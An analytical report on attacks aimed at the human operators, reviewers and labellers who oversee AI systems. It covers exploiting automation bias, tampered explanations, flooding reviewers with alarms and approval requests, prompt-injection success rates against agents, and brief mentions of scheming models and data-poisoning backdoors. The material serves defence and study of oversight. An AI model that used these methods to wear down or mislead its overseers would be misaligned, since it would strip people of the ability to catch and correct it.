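# Adversaries who target the human operators and reviewers of AI systems

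## The people who oversee AI systems and what an attacker gains from them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns particular people to monitor the system, trains them, and expects them to intervene when a risk appears. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The people who do this work are also targets, because an adversary who wants an AI system to cause harm or miss something can leave the model alone and target the person who would have caught the error.

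"Overseer" here means anyone whose judgement is used to catch or correct an AI system's errors. Operators are overseers who run or supervise a system while it works and can intervene. Reviewers judge individual outputs, alarms, requests or pieces of content. Labellers make the judgements that become a model's training or test data. One person can hold several of these roles.

### Five overseers at work

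Some hospitals use software that screens head scans for bleeding in the brain and moves the suspicious ones up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist decides what the scan shows and so, in practice, how soon the patient gets treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. Much of the gain seems to come from the reordering. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an analysis of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, against 7.6% for software that only sent a notification. But a bleed that the software ranks low has to wait. A radiologist who trusts a wrong result may miss the bleed or send a healthy patient for treatment. Even a radiologist who rejects a wrong result loses time. In one study in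 the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, wrong results added more than a minute to the median reading time.

A security analyst decides whether an alarm means a real intrusion and whether to cut a device off from the network. In a survey by SANS (2026), a security training organisation, 79% of security operations centres used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. An analyst who dismisses or neglects a real alarm gives the intruder time. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes an attack on the British outsourcing company Capita in March 2023. A high-priority alert came within ten minutes of the first breach, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour. The intruder stole the personal information of 6.6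 million people. The ICO's account does not mention AI, but the analyst faces the same decision whether an AI model or a simpler rule raises the alarm.

Software developers use coding agents, AI systems that write programs and run commands. Before a risky step, the agent may show an approval request, which asks the developer to permit the action. If the developer approves a harmful action, the agent can delete a production database or publish a company's secrets. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests.

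A content moderator decides whether a post stays up and, on appeal, whether a removed post comes back. Mistakes leave harmful material in view or silence someone who broke no rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, cites a *Guardian* report that Meta has cut human moderators in favour of AI. Employees told the newspaper that the AI wrongly removes posts and that users now find it harder to get such mistakes fixed. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. Both accounts could be true, since even a more accurate system makes some mistakes, and Meta now has fewer people to correct them.

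Labellers work furthest from any visible harm. They mark up images and text or rate a model's answers, and so control what the model learns to treat as correct. A bad label may cause no immediate harm, but the model can learn the error and repeat it in later outputs. A bad label in the test data can also hide the fault from developers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) notes that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger after release.

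### Attack, error and hazard

An attack on an overseer is a deliberate attempt to make the overseer's judgement fail, or to turn it to the attacker's own use. By this definition, the intruder who breached Capita's network did not attack the company's analysts. The ICO found that the operations centre was understaffed and had fallen well short of its response targets in at least six months before the breach, so the intruder benefited from slow reviewing without having caused it.

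Serious harm can also get past an overseer without an attacker. Anthropic re-examined coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged and found that 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. The approval step failed to stop these actions. A model can also mislead people without an attacker's involvement, by giving a fluent but wrong explanation or, as safety researchers worry, because it pursues its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists manipulation by model outputs as a predictable failure of oversight, along with time pressure, alert fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking).

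This section is about deliberate attacks. Evidence about ordinary human error is still relevant, because attackers exploit the same weaknesses, but error rates measured without an adversary do not carry over directly. Ordinary mistakes are more or less random, and a second reviewer catches some of them. An attacker chooses which case to target and when, watches what happens and tries again. It is therefore safer to treat those error rates as a lower bound than as a forecast of performance under attack.

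Attacks also differ from hazards. The *STPA Handbook* teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause harm. In it, John Thomas defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Losses include death, injury and the leak of sensitive information. The handbook warns analysts against listing "operator is distracted" as a hazard, since distraction is only a possible cause of one. In the hospital, the hazard would be that a patient with a brain bleed goes undiagnosed past the point where treatment helps. A distracted radiologist, a tampered ranking or a network outage could each cause that.

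A threat catalogue, such as MITRE ATLAS for AI systems, is a structured public list of attack techniques. It starts from what attackers do, whereas hazard analysis starts from the states a system must never reach. Hazard analysis can therefore identify an attack on a person that the catalogue omits.

### What an overseer needs, and how an attacker takes it away

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reduce the risks of an AI system only if they meet four conditions together: knowledge of the situation, power to intervene, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. They derived these conditions by analysis rather than experiment, and focused more on effectiveness than security. But the conditions also apply well to security, as Ditz and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security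 showed by treating each one as an asset to protect in their threat model of oversight.

Knowledge, or "epistemic access", means that the overseer knows enough, though not perfectly, about what the system is doing, which risks are near and which action would avert them. An attacker can remove this knowledge by falsifying what the overseer sees, for example by showing a radiologist a clean scan when the true one shows a bleed. An attacker can also remove it by tampering with the model, so that the system no longer behaves as its overseers have learned to expect.

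Sterz and colleagues use "causal power" to mean the power to intervene, which they define as the ability to make a relevant difference. In their example, a person whose stop button does not work only appears to have this power. An attacker can create the same situation by knocking out the network between an operator and the system. The operator may then understand what is happening but be unable to intervene.

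Self-control requires the overseer to be able to choose an action, carry it through, and keep paying attention in the meantime. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An attacker can deliberately wear down an overseer's attention, or threaten a moderator until someone else is in effect making the decisions. Ditz and colleagues also count stolen login details here, because the thief then acts in the overseer's name. This example fits a little awkwardly, since the overseer still controls their own actions, but the result for the supervised system is much the same.

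An overseer with all of this may still not want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist supervising a university admissions system who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. An attacker can bribe an overseer who had good intentions, or try to get an accomplice hired. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intent, but suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

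Because oversight needs all four conditions, an attacker needs to break only one, and will presumably choose the easiest. Training radiologists thoroughly in the software's weaknesses, for example, does little to protect a hospital against a tampered display. Weakening a condition can also be enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the context, so an attacker only has to push the overseer below the level the case requires, perhaps by shortening the time to respond by a few seconds.

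### Choosing between the person and the model

Attackers can often choose whether to target an AI system or the person overseeing it, and one reason to target the person is their authority. When a developer approves a command, the system is permitted to run it, and the log records an authorised action. The person also corrects the model's errors. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a wrong output may do no harm if the operator notices it, while a plausible one may do severe harm if it makes the operator miss a critical event. An attacker who fools the model must therefore also get the error past any competent person who checks its work. Disabling that check lets through errors the model makes on its own, although the attacker cannot choose which.

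Some evidence suggests that the person can be the weaker barrier. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature it ships. Both are reasons to distrust the exact figures, but the gap is very large. Nobody in the study tried to disguise the command, as an attacker might.

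Attackers also have practical reasons to target the people who oversee an AI system. They can reach a person by email or telephone without knowing anything about the model, and a lapse they induce may look like any other.

In other settings the model is the easier target. Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that manipulating a colleague takes social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or help), which organisations recognise as an attack and train their staff to resist. An AI agent has no such protection by default, and anyone who can influence the documents it reads may be able to steer it.

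How easily an attacker can steer an agent depends on the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 scenarios, ten times each, using attacks delivered through material the agents processed. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automated check running, and without added safeguards the success rate against its latest models averaged 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the machine, 19% of attempts succeeded, falling to about 6% with OpenAI's own automated review switched on. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the approval study, which measured something else, but some agents were much easier to steer than others in the same test. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy may well work on all of them, whereas deceiving an analyst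 compromises only that analyst. Where a company has removed its reviewers, attackers can target only the model and its automated checks.

An attacker can combine the two by steering the model so that its summary misleads the person who relies on it. Dykstra notes that different kinds of attack can reinforce one another, though an adversary often needs to exploit only the weakest point.

### Why blaming the overseer misses the fault

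Dykstra argues that when an overseer approves something dangerous, the fault lies in the system's design rather than the overseer's carelessness, and that an adversary can exploit this flaw deliberately. Organisations expect overseers to notice anomalies, challenge recommendations and intervene when automation goes wrong, often under time pressure. To do this, overseers need the right information from the system: someone approving a software patch needs evidence about whether it works, and someone intervening in an incident needs to know what the system is doing at that moment. If they get only a fluent summary and an "approve" button, diligence will not help much. Oversight then becomes what Dykstra calls an "accountability ritual", which an attacker can plan around, for example by acting when alarms are already piling up. The overseer becomes a "liability sink", Dykstra's term for someone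 who takes the blame for a decision they were in no position to make.

Nobody fully understands a modern AI system, so under the paper's proposal an organisation should state what it does understand, the evidence and assumptions behind this, who answers for it, what remains unknown and what the people concerned can do about it. The organisation should revise this account as the system changes. One consequence is that a coding agent that writes a patch should not also control the tests and the summary that a reviewer uses to judge it.

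Dykstra's paper uses hypothetical examples and proposes measurements without carrying them out, but evidence from elsewhere mostly supports it. The ICO fined Capita and faulted the staffing of its operations centre. Roughly six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is too many for individual carelessness to explain much. The argument is weaker for bribery, where the reviewer has made a choice, and Sterz and colleagues count personal qualities such as conscientiousness among the things that help oversight work. Even with bribery, the design determines how much damage one corrupt reviewer can do. *Rethinking Penetration Testing* similarly concludes that security testers should evaluate human review as they would any other security control, taking into account workload, time pressure, independent evidence and the operator's ability to challenge the AI.

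Attackers can defeat overseers in four main ways. They can exploit over-reliance by corrupting or suppressing the machine's advice when the person has stopped checking it. They can send so many alarms and approval requests that people respond slowly, carelessly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. They can alter the display path, which is every step between the true state of a system and what the overseer sees. Or they can target reviewers and labellers directly, deceiving them or recruiting them with money or threats.

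## Exploiting over-reliance on AI advice

Automation bias leads overseers to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting the software's report of a bleed on a healthy scan. An attacker can try to cause the first kind of error by corrupting the advice, or the second by suppressing a warning. Suppression is probably harder to notice, because a scan with a missing alert looks like a scan that never needed one.

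Before modern AI, people made both errors with conventional automation in aviation and in monitoring jobs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers used to study automation bias separately from complacency, in which an operator stops monitoring a machine properly. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained them as effects of attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task. Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training cured neither. On this account, the bias has little to do with laziness. Attackers can count on it because a busy person has good reason to pay less attention to a reliable machine.

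### Experiments with professionals

Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a hospital would presumably notice a product that erred on 12 scans in 40. The experiment shows how far radiologists will follow a source they have come to trust, but its figures are a poor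 guide to error rates in daily practice.

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

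That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger. Every physician in the trial had the training, so the result can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

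Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. Across 560 assessments, their revised estimates crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. In 38 of those, about 7% of the total, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, so the rate per wrong suggestion must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

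Differences between participants probably explain part of this spread. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers, who are paid per task and had no stake in questions such as whether an offender would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments, but it doesn't apply to the mammography result, where the people misled were radiologists reading mammograms.

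Researchers have measured errors of omission less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public, recorded automation bias at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both figures count only cases where people followed wrong advice. The study could not measure omissions because participants could not correct anything until the AI had given its view.

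In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), thirteen US physicians read 750 ultrasound images twice, once alone and once with AI, at least 28 days apart. They repeated the AI's error in 70% of cases when it missed an abnormality and in 76% when it raised a false alarm.

The physicians would have made some of those mistakes anyway. Working alone, they missed about 46% of abnormalities and raised false alarms on about 19% of normal images, and the AI may well have erred on the harder images. But their false alarms were four times as common where the AI had raised one. The difference in misses was smaller, 70% against 46%, and the software may have caused only part of it. Staff of Sonio, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper. Its main result was favourable, with physicians detecting 88.5% of abnormalities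 when they used the AI, up from 54.2%.

Omissions in text are also hard to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and about the same share of the omissions.

### What an adversary adds

An attacker can choose the case and would place errors where they do the most harm and people are least likely to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. *Position*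 (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a paper on how human behaviour changes attacks on AI, cites research showing that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the machine. Defenders should add extra checks in these situations.

High average accuracy can hide such an attack. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, found that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). If the figures for all participants are taken at face value, the AI would have to be wrong on nearly three-quarters of images before its advice lowered average accuracy. An attacker who corrupted 1% of the outputs would therefore leave a hospital's average accuracy much higher than it was without AI. To see the harm, the hospital would have to look separately at the cases where the advice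 was wrong, and it may not know which those are.

The attacker also benefits from the system's record of correct advice. The mammography readers saw 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Good software in a working hospital builds up such a record through normal use, so nobody has to arrange it.

### A model of when people defer

Fan and colleagues, who found that only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples engaged meaningfully with human factors, built a mathematical model of how trust affects an attack. A person works through a series of tasks with an AI and has a level of reliance on it. After each task, the person updates that level:

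new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest performance score

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the past counts. The person accepts the AI's answer when reliance is at or above a threshold, and decides alone otherwise. The full model also includes self-confidence, task risk, complexity and time pressure, but the comparison of attack timings leaves these out. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker knows how the person's reliance works and can corrupt the AI's answer but not the person's own judgement.

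Suppose the attacker can corrupt one of ten tasks. The AI normally errs on 20% of tasks and the person on 10%, the rates Fan and colleagues use in their simulation. Each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, and a successful attack always causes a wrong decision.

If the attack comes on the first task, the person loses 1, stops trusting the AI and handles the other nine tasks alone, at an expected loss of 0.1 each. The expected total is 1.9, or 0.19 per task. If the attack comes on the last task, the person defers to the AI on the first nine, at an expected loss of 0.2 each, and then loses 1. The expected total is 2.8, or 0.28 per task.

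The attack itself costs the same in both cases. The whole gap of 0.09 comes from the nine tasks that the person takes over after the early failure. It exists only because the person is more accurate than the AI and should not have been deferring to begin with. With no attack at all, a person who always deferred would lose 0.20 per task on average, so in this model an early attack leaves the person slightly better off than no attack. Changing the error rates changes the conclusion:

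| AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Mean loss, attack on first task | Mean loss, attack on last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the timing of the attack makes no difference. When the AI is more accurate, an early attack does more damage because it drives the person away from good advice. Fan and colleagues made the cautious assumption that the person is more accurate, and tried other values in their simulation. In some fields the bottom row, where the AI is more accurate, now looks more realistic. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that physicians using conventional resources scored 75% on written diagnostic cases, while the AI alone scored 87%.

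The result also depends on the person never handing control back to the AI. In the one-attack case, Fan and colleagues assume that someone who distrusts the AI judges all its later outputs to be failures, so trust cannot recover. With two attacks, they assume that trust does recover during the tasks in between. If the person in the one-attack case returned to the AI after doing one task without it, the mean loss from an early attack would be 0.27, and the advantage of waiting would shrink to 0.01.

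The simulation does not fit this analysis well either, because the simulated person loses trust much more slowly than the formulas assume. The formulas assume a low α, so that one bad result outweighs a good history, which Fan and colleagues consider closer to real behaviour. Their simulation sets α at 0.8, with a starting reliance of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7, and one part of it fixes the score for an attacked task at 0.3. Leaving out the other factors, reliance after an attack on the first task is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, exactly the threshold, at which the person still defers. With α at 0.2, reliance would fall to 0.40 and the person would take over at once.

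In the simulation, two attacks in ten tasks did the most damage, and more attacks didn't increase it because the simulated people began to override the AI. Fan and colleagues say well-spaced attacks succeed because trust recovers between them, but given these numbers, trust may never have lapsed. They tested no human subjects. The model helps show that a person's accuracy without the AI and the speed at which trust falls and returns matter, but it can't reliably predict when an attack would come.

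### Misleading explanations

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a later experiment by the same researchers, studied attacks that leave the AI's wrong answer as it is and change the explanation that comes with it. Each of the 205 participants saw an AI's answers to 40 questions. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, and 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

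People relied on the explanation in about 65% of ratings. In these ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished right from wrong answers better, giving wrong answers an average of 4.47 and right ones 5.76, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the ratings on wrong answers. Trust in wrong answers was also higher on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.

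The experiment measured self-reported trust, and someone who rates their trust in an answer at 4.5 out of 7 may still check it before acting. The two nearly equal averages also exclude participants who judged by something other than the explanation. Because the experiment compared wrong answers with right ones, the averages don't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without an explanation.

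In one study, participants' trust in each answer depended mainly on the accompanying explanation and little on earlier questions, although repeatedly spotting bad answers did gradually reduce trust. If overseers behave the same way, the system's record matters less than the reliance model implies, and a persuasive explanation could win the trust of even someone who has recently seen the AI fail.

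Physicians can also rely too much on AI advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

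The most worrying cases were those in which the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed supportive. The difference is very large, though the samples are small and the study didn't assign the convincing citations at random, so those questions may have been harder. Nobody in this study was trying to deceive the physicians, but an attacker able to tamper with the source documents could produce such cases on purpose. A hospital that buys a system with citations has to protect the documents as well as the model.

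Designers often offer explanations as a safeguard against over-reliance, but the evidence that they work is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

### When visible errors drive people away

People also often ignore machine advice. According to a Medical Economics report on a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, roughly 75% of relevant studies found algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override a machine's advice even after being told that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Reliance on AI advice can vary widely between settings. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*,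 participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

Fan and colleagues cite research in which users hesitated to rely on an AI after seeing just a few conspicuous errors. Corrupted advice has no effect once people stop listening to it, so an attacker who wants lasting influence has to keep the errors rare or hard to recognise. This limits the harm each compromised system can do, although some attackers may need only one error, such as a single missed bleed.

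Rejecting AI advice can also cause harm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist reviewed mammograms after a first reading, which in some cases came from an AI. The radiologist missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings, including 13 that the AI had flagged and the radiologist dismissed. Seven of these dismissals occurred when the AI's involvement was disclosed and six when it was concealed, so a general dislike of AI does not seem to explain them. The lesions were mostly small or subtle, and some would be easy to dismiss regardless of who flagged them.

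An attacker could try to deliberately make an AI fail so visibly that people discount its correct warnings. Fan and colleagues raise this possibility for self-driving cars, where a driver who has seen the system fail may keep overriding it when it is right. To fix over-reliance, a defender therefore has to teach overseers when to distrust the AI, which is much harder than telling them to trust it less.

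### Making people judge first

The most direct remedy is to make overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this order in their trial of 70 US physicians, without planting errors in the AI's advice. They randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis of each case before answering. The other 43 answered first, gave the AI their answers, read its analysis and could then revise.

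Judging first did not improve accuracy. Physicians who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%. This difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the study was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, those who saw the advice first did 8.9% better. Among participants who followed the instructions, judging first took about 15% longer, an average of 723 seconds per case compared with 631.

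These are the remedy's drawbacks when the AI is mostly right. The remedy should help when the advice is wrong, but the trial was not designed to measure that. This evidence doesn't justify rejecting the remedy or adopting it on the assumption that it works.

Everett and colleagues also found that seeing the physician's diagnoses first influenced the AI's own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers, but only 3% when it had gone first. The answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was explicitly instructed to disregard them. A physician may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it has partly copied the answer. A designer could avoid this by having the system store its own analysis before it receives the physician's, and show it only afterwards.

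Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's does not stop people from abandoning it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, yet they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one appeared to have support. But if an organisation records first answers, it can see when reviewers change their minds to match the AI, check a sample of those changes, and investigate if many turn out to be wrong. Without a first answer for comparison, it cannot tell whether the AI misled a reviewer or the reviewer made the mistake alone.

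Other remedies are cheaper but have less evidence behind them. The annotation experiment suggests making it as easy to correct the AI's output as to accept it, though it showed only that effort discourages correction. Warnings and training seem weak on their own. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of AI training.

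Fan and colleagues suggest randomising checks so that an attacker cannot predict when a person will verify an output, but they have not measured the effect. In their simulation, people who deferred only at a higher level of reliance were less vulnerable. However, the researchers acknowledge that extra verification slows work down and can make people needlessly sceptical of good advice.

Most of these measures work only when the AI gives advice that someone can question. To catch an error of omission, someone has to look at cases the AI did not flag. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the low-ranked head scans without seeing the ranking, soon enough to help a patient whose bleed the software missed. Each of these readings takes time from a scan the software marked as urgent, so the hospital would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

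## Flooding reviewers with alarms and approval requests

An attacker can use up a reviewer's time and attention by causing more alarms or approval requests than the reviewer can handle properly. Overload does harm in three ways: the queue grows faster than staff can clear it, people come to expect false alarms, and people switch the check off. Hiring more reviewers will shorten the queue, but it won't make people take alarms more seriously or turn a disabled check back on, so a defender needs to know which problem they have.

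### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose a reviewer can clear 30 items an hour and 25 arrive. If an attacker adds 10 items an hour, the reviewer falls 5 further behind every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 items are waiting, and a new one waits 80 minutes. If the flood then stops, the backlog shrinks by only 5 items an hour, so clearing it takes another eight hours.

Delays begin before the queue overflows, because items don't arrive evenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is:

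1 ÷ (items the reviewer can clear per hour − items arriving per hour)

This is 12 minutes with 25 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes with 29. Four extra items an hour would make the average decision take five times as long, even though the department would still nominally have enough staff.

Workloads can be heavy even without an attacker. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on intrusion detection, a typical large company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. That is about 100 an hour, so if each analyst reviewed 30 an hour, the centre would need four on duty at all times. In intensive care, one patient generates 150 to 400 alarms per nursing shift, according to figures cited in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, a Polish pilot study. Responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time,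 and only 5% to 13% of them lead to any clinical response.

### When people expect a false alarm

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 events, of which 10 are real threats. If it detects 90% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events, it produces 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms are real. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

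If an attacker provokes 400 more false alarms, the detector still catches the same 9 threats, but they are among about 509 alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large security centre where the share was much lower, with only about 0.01% of daily alerts linked to real attacks.

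People seem to adjust their effort to such odds. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, a study at Kenyatta National Hospital, quotes a rule of thumb that staff respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they believe to be 90% reliable, and to about 10% from one they believe to be 10% reliable. An analyst who followed this rule exactly, choosing alarms at random, would investigate about 9 alarms both before and after the flood, but the expected number of real threats among them would fall from about 0.7 to 0.2. A manager who watched only the analyst's workload would see nothing wrong. Real staff probably do better, because they don't choose at random. According to the same study, nurses also consider the patient's condition, how long an alarm lasts and how rarely the device sounds.

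Rare targets are also harder to catch because someone who has found nothing in the last thousand items may search the next one less carefully. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites research in which human operators performed worse when real events were unlikely and false alarms common. Analysts who monitor intrusion detection systems often face both conditions, with false alarm rates above 95%. But researchers had published few controlled experiments on analysts by then, so the size of the effect in security work was uncertain.

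Much of the other evidence comes from hospitals, where estimates of how many alarms are false vary widely. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and reports that staff respond to them slowly or ignore them. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that counted about 40 alarms per patient per hour and classified only 15.3% of them as false. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. An alarm can correctly report a brief drop in heart rate that needs no treatment, and nurses may learn to ignore such alarms as readily as false ones.

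Alarm fatigue can kill, though it is hard to say how often. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 and attributes them to neglected alarms. A count like this can't separate deaths caused by fatigue from those caused by short staffing or a badly set device.

### When people switch the check off

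Overloaded people also weaken or silence alarms. The same hospital study describes staff who reset alarm limits to ranges unsafe for patients, or silence the alarms altogether. Security teams write exclusions, which stop a detection rule from firing on certain events. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that exclusions meant to suppress false positives accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there.

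Muting a detection rule can make a monitoring system seem to work normally while it misses more threats. In the example with 10,000 events, suppose one rule raised a third of the ordinary alarms, true and false alike, and all 400 of the induced ones. If the staff mute that rule, about 73 alarms remain, of which 6 are real. The share of real alarms returns to 8%, as it was before the flood, but 3 of the 9 threats no longer raise an alarm. The attacker can then stop the flood, and unlike a backlog, which would start to shrink, the muting lasts until someone remembers to undo it.

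Developers do the same with approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

### The Uber breach

In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems through an outside contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) explains that the attacker, who had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web, repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

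From there the attacker reached several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools including Slack and G-Suite. The attacker posted a message to the whole company, downloaded internal Slack messages and took information from a tool the finance team used for invoices. Uber had found no changes to its code and no sign that the attacker had reached the databases holding users' sensitive information, but its investigation was still under way.

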